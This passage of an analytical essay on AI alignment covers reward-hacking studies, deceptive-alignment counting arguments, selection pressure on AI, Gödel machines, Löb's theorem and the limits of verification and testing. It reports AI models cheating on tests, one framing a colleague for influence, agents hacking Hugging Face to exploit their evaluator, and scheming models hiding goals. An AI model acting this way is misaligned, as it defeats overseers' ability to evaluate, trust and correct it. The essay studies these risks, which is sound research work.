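- Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, worked with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Reward hacking was easy to produce, but wider misbehaviour was patchy. Among models told about the exploits in their prompts, the worst averaged only 4–6% misaligned responses. One model trained on documents about the exploits averaged about 13%, mostly because in 65% of trials of one test it framed a colleague to increase its own influence. Inoculation prompting gave no clear benefit.
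- In Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, two large models found the exploits for themselves, without any hints. They became frequent cheats, and one often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. On Anthropic's six tests of wider misbehaviour, both scored close to zero, apart from one test that one of them had sometimes failed even before the training.
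- Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, did reproduce the effect. They gave the 70-billion-weight model Llama 3.3 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, and described the exploits in its prompt. Across five training runs the cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment. With inoculation prompting, scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

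In both studies that found a strong effect, the researchers had told the model about the exploits beforehand. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that this may lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character, whereas their own models seem to have learned separate tricks. This is plausible, but the studies also used different models and tasks, which could also explain the different results. Yudelson and Ivanov's models weren't immune to broad misalignment, since both developed it when fine-tuned on examples of bad behaviour.

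Inoculation prompting also isn't a reliable solution. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), at least one training run with the technique still produced broad misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained with inoculation prompting to write insecure code could still misbehave when given some harmless-looking prompts.

Jose and Stastny found that models' statements about cheating were a poor guide to how being rewarded for it would change them, which is a further problem for learning a model's goals by asking about them. Before the reward-hacking training, they trained some models on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. These models spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat they were more misaligned than the others, scoring 0.37 to 0.55.

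Outside such experiments, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the agents did this as part of an effort to learn how to exploit the automated system that evaluated their answers. The investigators relied heavily on one of the models involved and weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied to them.

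### Is human evolution a good comparison?

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) makes the same comparison with evolution as his book with Soares. In it, evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives. Selection applied this simple, exact criterion for a very long time, but people want things that used to go along with it, such as sex and sweet food. Yudkowsky concluded that even training hard on an exact score doesn't produce a system that will keep pursuing that score in new surroundings.

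In two 2023 essays, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* and *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that evolution differs in kind from training because it never trained a brain. It selected genomes, which set up a brain's learning machinery and basic rewards, and each brain then learned for itself. Both the size of the genome and the pace of selection support his argument. The human genome has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes, which is too little to specify each of a brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network directly. Evolution also gets only one round of selection in a 25-year human generation, during which a brain has nearly 800 million seconds to learn.

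Pope also denied that modern people are an example of a trained system going wrong in new surroundings. A person who loves ice cream learned to love it by eating it. Our ancestors had different experiences and learned different tastes, so comparing us with them is like comparing two training runs on different data. He thought human learning within a lifetime was a better comparison for AI training, and people do usually come to value the kinds of things that have rewarded them.

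Pope is right that we can learn little from human evolution about how far, or how often, an AI's goals will differ from what it was trained for. But one example is enough to establish Yudkowsky's narrower claim that optimising for a score doesn't have to create a desire for that score. CoinRun is such an example, and it involves gradient descent rather than evolution. The same uncertainty remains in the comparison Pope prefers, where a child whose grandmother rewards good marks with chocolate may come to value learning, marks, chocolate or her approval, and the reward alone doesn't determine which.

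Another difference from evolution is more hopeful for AI. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could hardly have adopted it as a goal. A language model is trained on a large amount of text about what people want before it is trained with rewards, so it can at least learn what the intended goal is. It may still not adopt that goal, just as Sotala's charismatic psychopath knew how other people expected him to feel but didn't feel that way.

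### Counting possible goals

Some arguments for pessimism rest on counting goals. In a common version, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a huge variety of goals would give a clever model a reason to behave well in training so that it can pursue them later, a pattern called deceptive alignment. Only a narrow range of goals would make it behave well because it wants what its trainers want. According to this argument, a model that behaves well is therefore probably deceptively aligned.

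In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) objected that the same reasoning would also prove that neural networks can't learn anything useful. Suppose a network sorts inputs with ten yes-or-no features into two categories, so there are 1,024 possible inputs, and it trains on the right answers for half of them. There are 2⁵¹² ways to answer the other half, and all of them fit the training data perfectly. Fewer than one in 10⁸⁰ of these would get even 90% of the remaining answers right. If training picked among them at random, the network would do no better than guessing on new inputs. Real networks usually do far better because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

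Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's weights, or simple programs, rather than behaviours. Training finds settings of the weights, and far more settings may produce a given simple behaviour than a given complicated one. Counting settings or simple programs would correctly predict that networks generalise well, but it might still favour schemers if many simple goals would lead a model to scheme.

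This means a counting argument could still work, but nobody has carried out such a count for a real language model, so the number of imaginable goals is very weak evidence by itself. Belrose and Pope's point isn't entirely reassuring either, because the biases that help networks generalise can also favour the wrong goal, as they did in CoinRun by favouring running to the right. Finding out which goals training favours takes experiments or a much better theory.

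### Breeding and competition

Developers choose the score an AI system is trained on, but AI systems also compete for customers and funding, and nobody designs that competition as a whole. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, has argued that AI has no need of a survival instinct because it never went through natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, replied in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that it is going through natural selection now. He argued that AI meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more descendants. AI models differ, new ones inherit features from old ones, and companies copy what succeeds. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, so Hendrycks expected competition to favour AI agents that are deceptive and power-seeking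 and have weak moral constraints.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accepted that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but noted that dog breeding does too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and a dog that attacks people rarely reproduces. They argued that selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, whereas people still decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release. They also noted that developers borrow ideas across product lines and redesign systems in big leaps, which makes AI development less like biological evolution. They cautioned that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, because people can also breed for aggression.

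A rough model shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose each new generation of products gives pushy AI systems an advantage *a* over the rest, and people detect and withdraw a fraction *d* of the pushy ones. The ratio of pushy systems to others is then multiplied each generation by

(1 + *a*)(1 − *d*)

With a 20% advantage and no detection, pushy systems grow from 1% of the total to half in about 25 generations. If people detect and withdraw one in five of them each generation, the multiplier is 0.96 and they die out. If people withdraw only one in ten, the multiplier is 1.08 and they still reach half, in about 60 generations. Neither Hendrycks nor his critics have measured the advantage *a* or the detection rate *d* for real AI systems.

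Boudry (2025), in a summary also called *The Selfish Machine*, argued that *a* might even be negative, since customers want safe products. Flying became much safer in a competitive industry, partly because airlines that neglect safety lose passengers, and nuclear power became safer too. Even hostile governments, he wrote, have no use for weapons that turn on their makers. This seems right for faults that people can see. Plane crashes are hard to hide, but a buyer can't easily tell whether an AI agent would behave differently if it had more power. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that a breeder "can act only on external and visible characters", and the same limit applies to training.

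They considered the objection that an intelligent AI might see what its breeders want and hide its selfishness. They answered that the AI would already have to be selfish to do this, so the objection risks being circular, and that they knew of no good reason to expect deception to build up over many generations without the designers stopping it. Ofria's programs are at least a small example of such a build-up. They competed to copy themselves while a test removed the faster ones, and they evolved ways to get past the test, though their only initial selfishness was that they copied themselves. A market that rewards capable systems while safety tests remove the visibly dangerous ones has a similar structure. Ofria eventually succeeded, but he could watch every program in its normal environment and delete it at will.

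Selfishness might also arise without competition, because a system can hardly achieve its goals if someone switches it off. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside as outside the scope of their paper, so their answer to Hendrycks doesn't settle whether AI systems will try to preserve themselves. They did agree with him about one case, in which AI systems begin copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing time. The systems would then have "gone feral". People would no longer control which ones reproduced, and blind selection could favour the dangerous ones.

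## Can a hand-designed mind be proved to keep its goal as it rewrites itself?

Yudkowsky hoped that a hand-designed AI would prove each change to its own code correct before making it. Unlike selection or training, a proof can cover cases that nobody has tried. Two theorems of mathematical logic, Rice's and Löb's, limit what such an AI could prove, but they rule out less than people often suppose. Writing down the right goal may be harder than proving that the AI keeps it.

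### Why there is no universal checker

Rice's theorem rules out a universal test for any non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning what the program outputs for each input, however the code is written. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Multiplying correctly and always outputting an even number are both examples.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Now suppose someone had a perfect checker for some property, which we can call "safe".

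1. Take a program that runs forever and outputs nothing, and suppose that it counts as unsafe. (If it counts as safe, the argument works with the two labels swapped.)
2. Take any program *S* that is safe.
3. To find out whether some other program *M* ever stops, write a new program that first runs *M*, ignores the result, and then does exactly what *S* does.
4. If *M* stops, the new program behaves like *S*, so it is safe. If *M* never stops, the new program never outputs anything, so it is unsafe.
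5. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether *M* stops. No procedure can do that for every *M*, so the perfect checker can't exist.

The argument fails if the checker may sometimes decline to answer. Suppose it accepts a program only when the programmer supplies a proof that the program is safe. Chip-makers' proof checkers work this way. A programmer who writes "double the input" can prove in one line that every whole number produces an even output. The checker will reject some safe programs, including some from step 3 where nobody knows whether *M* stops. But a designer, like Yudkowsky's bridge-builder, needs only one design that passes, and a self-improving AI could skip any rewrite it couldn't prove safe.

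Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, added that Rice's theorem deals with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. But a program that reads just 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible inputs, too many to test one by one, so a useful proof has to cover huge numbers of them at once.

### A machine that waits for a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist then working in Switzerland and Germany, designed the Gödel machine to rewrite itself only when it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. It works as follows:

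1. The machine starts with a problem-solving program, which may be mediocre, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it.
2. Its designers give it axioms, which are statements it may assume. These describe its hardware, its own starting code, what they know about its surroundings, and the rules of probability. They also define a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.
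3. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove things about them. It can extend a proof only by valid steps.
4. It looks for a proof that rewriting now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.
5. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

In symbols, the machine has to prove that

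*U*(rewrite now) > *U*(keep searching)

The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite that the machine might find later, so the machine won't accept a small improvement that would prevent a larger one. Schmidhuber proved that every accepted rewrite is optimal in this sense, if the axioms are consistent. The machine needn't calculate either utility, only prove which is higher. It may be easy to prove, for example, that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

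The machine can replace its utility function only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the existing one. This is Yudkowsky's murder pill argument with the added requirement of a proof. A 2016 mathematical analysis supports the principle, showing that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent (a program that chooses actions) foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function.

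In practice the search would be extremely slow. Schmidhuber's initial proof searcher tries short proof-writing programs first and gives each one a share of time that halves with every extra bit of length. If the program it needs is 100 bits long, he guarantees only that the search will take no more than about 10³⁰ times as long as running that program alone. The machine could speed up its own searcher, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to find the proof for that change.

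In 2012 Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber reported on their attempt to build a Gödel machine. They had built a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, on which a program can inspect and alter itself as it runs. In MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink said that an ordinary desktop computer gave such a program about 50 million opportunities a second to start inspecting itself, and he regarded that part of the problem as solved. He was still describing the virtual machine's rules in a form that a program running on it could reason about. It was also unclear how well theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that included the prover itself. The project therefore had a platform for a Gödel machine, but not yet a program that improved itself by proof. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a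 survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, count the project among the early attempts to narrow the gap between ideal models and practical systems.

### Why a system can't vouch for its equal

Steunebrink mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. Let *T* be a formal system that can do arithmetic, and let *P* be any statement. It would be natural for *T* to trust its own proofs and accept that "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that *T* can prove this only when it can already prove *P* itself. With □*P* for "*T* proves *P*" and ⊢ for "proves", the theorem is:

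If *T* ⊢ (□*P* → *P*), then *T* ⊢ *P*

The proof uses a sentence *Q* that refers to itself. *Q* states: "If *T* proves *Q*, then *P* is true."

1. Suppose *T* proves *Q*. *T* can verify its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves *Q*. Combining this with *Q* itself gives *P*. So if *T* proves *Q*, then *T* proves *P*.
2. *T* can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so it knows that proving *Q* would lead to proving *P*.
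3. By assumption, *T* also accepts that if it proves *P*, then *P* is true. It can therefore conclude that if it proves *Q*, then *P* is true.
4. That conclusion is *Q*, so *T* has now proved *Q*.
5. By step 1, *T* also proves *P*.

Now let *P* be "0 = 1". If *T* could prove that any proof it has of "0 = 1" is correct, it would prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) similarly concludes that generative models, treated as formal systems, can't achieve unrestricted self-verification.

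This causes trouble for an agent that acts only when *T* proves the action safe. Suppose it wants to build a faster successor that uses the same *T* and follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, just as nobody can list a stronger chess player's moves in advance. It has to argue in general terms:

- The successor will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
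- If *T* proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
- So everything the successor does will be safe.

The middle line is the kind of trust that Löb's theorem restricts. The agent can prove it for a particular action only if it can already prove that action safe. If it could prove the line for every conceivable action, it could also prove that dangerous actions are safe. The agent therefore can't use this argument to approve its equal. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

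The Gödel machine seems to have the same problem. Before adopting a slightly different proof searcher, the machine has to show that the rewrites the new searcher later accepts will be useful, and the obvious argument assumes that everything the new searcher proves is true. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem guarantees that a rewrite is good if the machine finds the required proof, but not that the proof exists.

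*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the Löbian obstacle rules out "full certification" of a successor, and proposes approximate trust for a limited period instead. This conclusion is too broad if "full certification" means proof of any safety property. Löb's theorem blocks one general argument, but an agent may still be able to prove that a successor has a particular property, or approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system.

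### A chain of trust that runs downhill

If each agent approves a weaker successor, the successors form a chain. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with an added axiom that everything *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same axiom about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₃ can approve a successor that uses *T*₂, which can approve one that uses *T*₁, which can approve one that uses *T*₀. The chain stops there because an agent that uses *T*₀ can't approve a successor that also uses *T*₀.

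Designers can start higher, at *T*₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, which allows the million rewrites that Yudkowsky and colleagues had in mind, but the limit is still fixed in advance. Starting with a system that trusts every *T*ₙ at once doesn't help much either, because its successor has to use some particular *T*ₙ, and from there only *n* steps remain. The successors eventually lose the ability to approve further successors, but they needn't become less intelligent in any ordinary sense. Each may be faster and better informed than the last, and *T*₀ is enough for a great deal of engineering.

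Research on "tiling agents" looks for designs that an agent can pass on to its successors indefinitely, as one tile pattern can cover a floor. One early construction uses an endless chain of formal systems. Each system trusts the next if none of the first *n* candidate proofs shows a contradiction in standard set theory, and *n* rises by one at each step. An agent can in principle check its own condition by going through a finite list, but no system in the chain can prove that all the conditions hold. Each successor still reasons in a slightly weaker system than its maker.

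In their 2015 work on proof-producing reflection, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used the theorem prover HOL4 to build a model of HOL4's own logic, so that a proof about the model could establish the corresponding statement outside it. They had to assume that an extremely large infinite set exists, which HOL4's usual axioms can't prove. With this assumption, working software can take one step of trust from a system down to a weaker one, but repeating the step requires further assumptions of the same kind. Ren and colleagues describe the work as a technical route for agents to reason about their own reasoning.

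An agent can also reason with probabilities instead of requiring certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Its probabilities become more coherent over time, so that a bookmaker with limited computing power can't easily exploit them, and it can reason about its own beliefs without contradiction. But its early beliefs can be almost anything, which is a serious weakness in an agent that has to judge its first rewrites correctly.

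### Results from 2025 and 2026

Demski and colleagues gave a new tiling result for agents that maximise expected utility. Their agent follows updateless decision theory, so it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before finding out which situation it was in. They showed that, under five assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because a modification would only force a later choice that the agent expects to make at least as well without it.

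Suppose the agent will choose tomorrow between option A, worth 10, and option B, worth 6. Tonight it can rewire itself so that it has to take A. If it is certain it will pick A anyway, the rewiring gains nothing. But if it thinks there is a 20% chance it will pick B by mistake, leaving the choice open is worth only 9.2 on average, and the rewiring gains 0.8. The theorem excludes this case by assuming the agent knows how good its future choice will be, even though it may not know which choice it will make. Demski and colleagues admit this is a strong assumption and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

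*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, relaxes that assumption. In their proof, an agent that misjudges its future choice by some amount can expect to gain at most that amount by modifying itself. The incentive to self-modify would disappear only if the error shrank to zero as the agent learned, for every choice it could rewire.

These are theoretical advances, but they are far from Yudkowsky's plan. Each modification in the 2025 theorem changes exactly one response to one observation and can't trigger other modifications, whereas a self-improving AI would try to replace its whole planner. An agent that doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself may also be indifferent, and the theorem doesn't settle whether an indifferent agent will do so. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and expect even their planned improvements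 to remain "woefully unrealistic".

*Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of *P* in Löb's theorem may have to be than the proof that *P* is true if *T* can prove it. Real agents have limited computing power and can search only for proofs up to a certain length, so an answer would show how tightly the theorem constrains them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the existing results on goal preservation as conditional and limited to idealised agents. It also points out that once an AI changes the mechanism that selects its successors, someone has to check the old guarantees again.

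Some critics doubt that the Löbian obstacle matters much, since people predict their own future behaviour fairly well without proving that their reasoning is sound. Defenders of the research answer that people don't rewrite their minds a billion times, and that a system that did would need more than ordinary confidence in each rewrite. But a lab that approves ten new versions a year and can return to the previous one doesn't need to overcome the Löbian obstacle.

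### Goertzel's objection of 2002

Goertzel had raised a different problem before Schmidhuber published his design. *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002), a message to the SL4 mailing list on 8 March 2002, contains a draft passage from a book about his AI project, Novamente. The system represented its goals as nodes in a large network of concepts. It didn't need a fixed hierarchy of goals, but its designers could make one node, "MaximizeFriendliness", dominate the others by constantly activating it and encouraging the system to treat other goals as means to it. Goertzel doubted that even this would keep a self-modifying system friendly.

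Goertzel asked what would happen if the AI made a small mistake while trying to preserve its friendliness, and became slightly worse at judging what is friendly. He thought such an error was almost inevitable at some point. The AI would then use its less accurate judgment to choose its next modification, which might make its judgment worse again. Yudkowsky, as Goertzel understood him, expected an AI clever enough for sophisticated self-modification to be sufficiently free of such errors, but Goertzel wasn't so sure.

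A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose every rewrite adds a new error of size *δ*, and also changes the existing error by a fraction *g*. The error *e* after each rewrite is then

*e*(new) = (1 + *g*) × *e*(old) + *δ*

| What happens to the existing error at each rewrite | Total error after 1,000 rewrites |
|---|---|
| It grows by 1%, because a worse judge makes worse changes | about 2,100,000 *δ* |
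| It stays the same | 1,000 *δ* |
| It shrinks by 1%, because something corrects it | about 100 *δ* |

The error levels off if each rewrite corrects it slightly, but grows without limit if each rewrite amplifies it, even slightly. Nobody has measured *g* for a mind that rewrites itself, so neither Yudkowsky's confidence nor Goertzel's doubt is based on evidence about the value of *g*.

Goertzel also thought that friendliness could drift without any mistake. He argued that every concept in a mind is defined implicitly by its relations to all the others. When the AI modifies itself, many of those other concepts change, so the friendliness node may look the same but mean something different. Adding a goal of never letting the concept of friendliness change substantially therefore might not prevent the drift.

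An AI that manages a hospital's electricity might have the goal "never cut the power to a patient". Suppose it rewrites itself to use a faster database, in which "patient" means only someone who has been admitted. The wording of the goal is unchanged, but it no longer covers a person on a ventilator who is waiting to be admitted.

Goertzel suspected that keeping the full meaning of friendliness constant was impossible, even for a superhuman Novamente. He allowed that it might invent a way to do so, but its idea of friendliness might have drifted by then. The best remedy he could suggest was continual contact with friendly people, because minds that interact a lot tend to keep similar concepts. In the model above, that contact would supply the correction. He didn't claim this remedy was certain to work.

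Proofs could largely answer his point about inherited error. If an AI must prove that each rewrite satisfies the original definition of its goal, rather than its latest understanding of that definition, a slight misjudgment doesn't pass to the next version, because a proof is either valid or invalid. This requires an exact definition of the goal and a way around the Löbian obstacle.

No proof described here answers his point about meaning. The 2025 tiling theorem takes the agent's utility function as given, so it doesn't cover changes in the concepts behind it. The Gödel machine's goal has a fixed meaning, but only because it is about rewards that enter the machine as data. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an axiom adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The machine could preserve that goal through any number of rewrites, but the goal would still be only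 about those two bits, whatever had set them. Schmidhuber noted that in some "uninteresting" environments, where the machine gets the most reward by triggering it as fast as possible, it might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

Goertzel's claim that every concept depends on all the others needn't hold for every design. "Multiply" means the same thing in a chip however its designers rearrange the circuits, because arithmetic fixes the meaning. But nobody has defined friendliness mathematically, so his objection still applies to it.

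### What the proof is about

A formal proof can show that code meets its specification, but not that the specification expresses what people want. The evolved sorting program that always returned an empty list passed a test that checked only whether the output was in order. If the researchers had used that test as a specification, they could have proved the program correct for every possible input. This specification is easy to fix by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. People can see that these two conditions are enough because they know exactly what sorting is.

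Friendliness has no comparable definition, and a stand-in for it could fail even if the AI never changed its goal. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) includes a formal result in which a self-improving system's true score falls because the measure it optimises differs from the real objective.

Engineers have mostly succeeded in proving that some small, well-understood programs match their specifications. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the central program that allocates memory and processor time and keeps other programs separate). A team in Australia completed the main proof in 2009.

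| seL4 in 2009 | Size or effort |
|---|---|
| Program code covered by the proof | about 8,700 lines of C |
| Proof | about 200,000 lines |
| Work to design and write the kernel | about 2 person-years |
| Work on the proof, including new tools and methods | about 20 person-years |
| Part of that work specific to seL4 | about 11 person-years |

Testing and use had found 16 defects in the C code, and the verification found another 144. The finished proof showed that, for every input, the code does what the specification requires.

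The seL4 team had to assume that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly, though later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The specification also left out timing. The proofs were therefore correct but gave no protection against attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown, disclosed in 2018, which extract secrets from processors by measuring tiny differences in timing.

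Verifying seL4's 8,700 lines took 11 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take well over 1,000 person-years, if the work grew only in proportion to the code. Nobody knows how long a hand-written general intelligence would be, and a self-improving one would need new proofs whenever it changed. Automated provers can do a growing share of that work, but they can't decide what the specification should contain. The most abstract description of seL4's behaviour is roughly 5,000 lines long, and its developers could write it because they already knew in detail what a kernel should do.

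## What can be shown about a trained system whose workings nobody wrote?

The seL4 team proved properties of code they had written themselves. Nobody wrote the weights of a trained network, but the finished network is still an exact formula, and its owner has every number in it. People can therefore prove statements about it without understanding how it works. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, since it rules out only a universal checker. However, the proofs take a lot of computing, and it is hard to find statements worth proving.

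### Proofs about networks

Neural-network verification starts with a region of possible inputs and a condition that the output should meet for every input in that region. A program searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. It also tries to calculate a bound on the output that would rule out counterexamples.

Many networks consist mainly of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into 0. Take a network with one input, *x*, between −1 and 1. One unit computes ReLU(*x*), another computes ReLU(−*x*), and the output is their sum. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

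1. Each unit by itself can produce anything from 0 to 1, so the sum is at most 2. This bound is too loose.
2. Now split the region. If *x* is 0 or more, the second unit produces 0, so the sum is at most 1.
3. If *x* is 0 or less, the first unit produces 0, and the sum is again at most 1.
4. The two cases cover every input, so the output never exceeds 1.5.

This proof covers every number between −1 and 1, although nobody ran the network on any of them. But each extra unit can double the number of cases, so a proof for a network with 300 units might need 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to check one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but no known method always finds one quickly when one exists. In practice, the paper's program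 could ignore many of the units, which made the search much shorter than the worst case.

Katz and colleagues tested their verification method on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes in five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder. It advises either "clear of conflict" or a turn. Among other things, they proved that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never if the intruder is close enough and on a collision course. The proofs cover only the network's advice, and a faulty sensor could still give the network the wrong distance.

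Verification has improved a lot since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Some of the ACAS Xu problems originally took days, and the contest now allows 116 seconds for each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. But people chose these problems with such tools in mind and sometimes simplified the networks to suit the tools, so α,β-CROWN wouldn't do nearly as well on networks in general.

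| Network in the contest | Number of weights | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | The controlled system stays within safe limits |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is right over whole ranges of positions and speeds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
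| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if certain pixels change slightly |

The control systems come closest to the thermostat argument. A tool has to prove that a system will never leave its safe limits, whichever allowed state it starts from. The proof covers a trained network, but the systems have only two to six state variables, and the proof assumes that the physics built into the problem is accurate.

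The tools can also be wrong. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. When a tool reports that it has proved a property, it usually doesn't supply a proof that a simple checker could verify line by line, whereas chip-makers' tools do. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. Vibecheck, the runner-up, had no recorded errors, but its makers had a language model write it over two months. With a checkable proof, nobody would have to trust either the tool or the model that wrote it.

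### How far this is from a language model

A 175-billion-weight language model from 2020 is more than 1,000 times larger than VGG-16, the largest network in the table. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to calculate bounds for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019. The bounds are meant to show whether the model's next word stays the same when the numbers representing the text shift very slightly. Some of the bounds were wrong at first, so the researchers raised a safety multiplier from 1.5 to 2. They then found no errors in 450 checks on 150 examples, some of them from a smaller model. At one setting, the higher multiplier reduced the share of cases they could certify from 54% to 40%. The result is useful, but it isn't a proof like the one for ACAS Xu, because the researchers justify the multiplier by the lack of errors in a sample.

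Guarantees can be hard to get even for small networks. In one group of contest problems, a network labelled 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly, but a verifier could guarantee only 66% of the labels against changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel. A similar network labelled 57% correctly, and a verifier could guarantee 35% against changes of up to 8/255.

Faster computers would help verify larger networks, but people would still have to decide what to prove. With aircraft, geometry defines "far away" and "on a collision course". That is harder with language, as the sentence classifier shows. Part of its job is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A large language model first turns the sentence into 30 numbers, and the tiny classifier labels those numbers. For each sentence, the proof has to cover the smallest box that contains the numbers for a collected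 set of paraphrases. It covers every point in that box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the large model that produces the numbers.

Nobody knows how to define a set of inputs that contains every harmful request and nothing else, or how to write "benefits people" as a formal condition on the output. An AI agent also acts through a long series of outputs, and each new input depends on how people and other software respond. Nobody can currently prove that a leading language model is friendly, both because the models are too large and because friendliness is so hard to specify.

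### What a clean test record implies

Testing works the same way for a network with 13,000 weights or a trillion, and it can check for any property that testers can recognise when they see it. However, the result is only a bound on how often failures happen.

The earlier figure for 3,000 clean tests, a failure rate of no more than about one in 1,000, comes from a general rule. To get it, find the failure rate *p* at which a system would pass *n* independent tests in a row only 5% of the time:

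(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests passed without a failure | Failure rate, at 95% confidence | Failures this still allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | below 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | below 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | below 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | below 0.0001% | 1 |

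The true rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero, but the tests can't establish that. If one of 3,000 tests fails, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Testers who write 30 scenarios and reword each a hundred times have 3,000 tests. If the wording makes no difference, though, they have learned about only 30 cases, and the limit is about 10%.

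The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose a system fails only in one rare situation, and then half the time. If that situation makes up one in 100,000 tests, the system has a 98.5% chance of passing all 3,000. If the situation makes up one in 100 real uses, perhaps because customers find a new purpose for the product, there will be about 5,000 failures in a million uses. That is five times the testers' limit, even though they met their own standards.

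Conditions often change when tasks get longer, and small risks at each step add up, as they do over many rewrites. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, and concluded that an evaluation is most useful when it matches the mix and length of tasks in real use. This conclusion is right, and the new evaluations reportedly led to safer behaviour. But OpenAI could build them only after the failures had happened, which makes this a poor method for failures that must not happen even once.

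### When the model recognises the test

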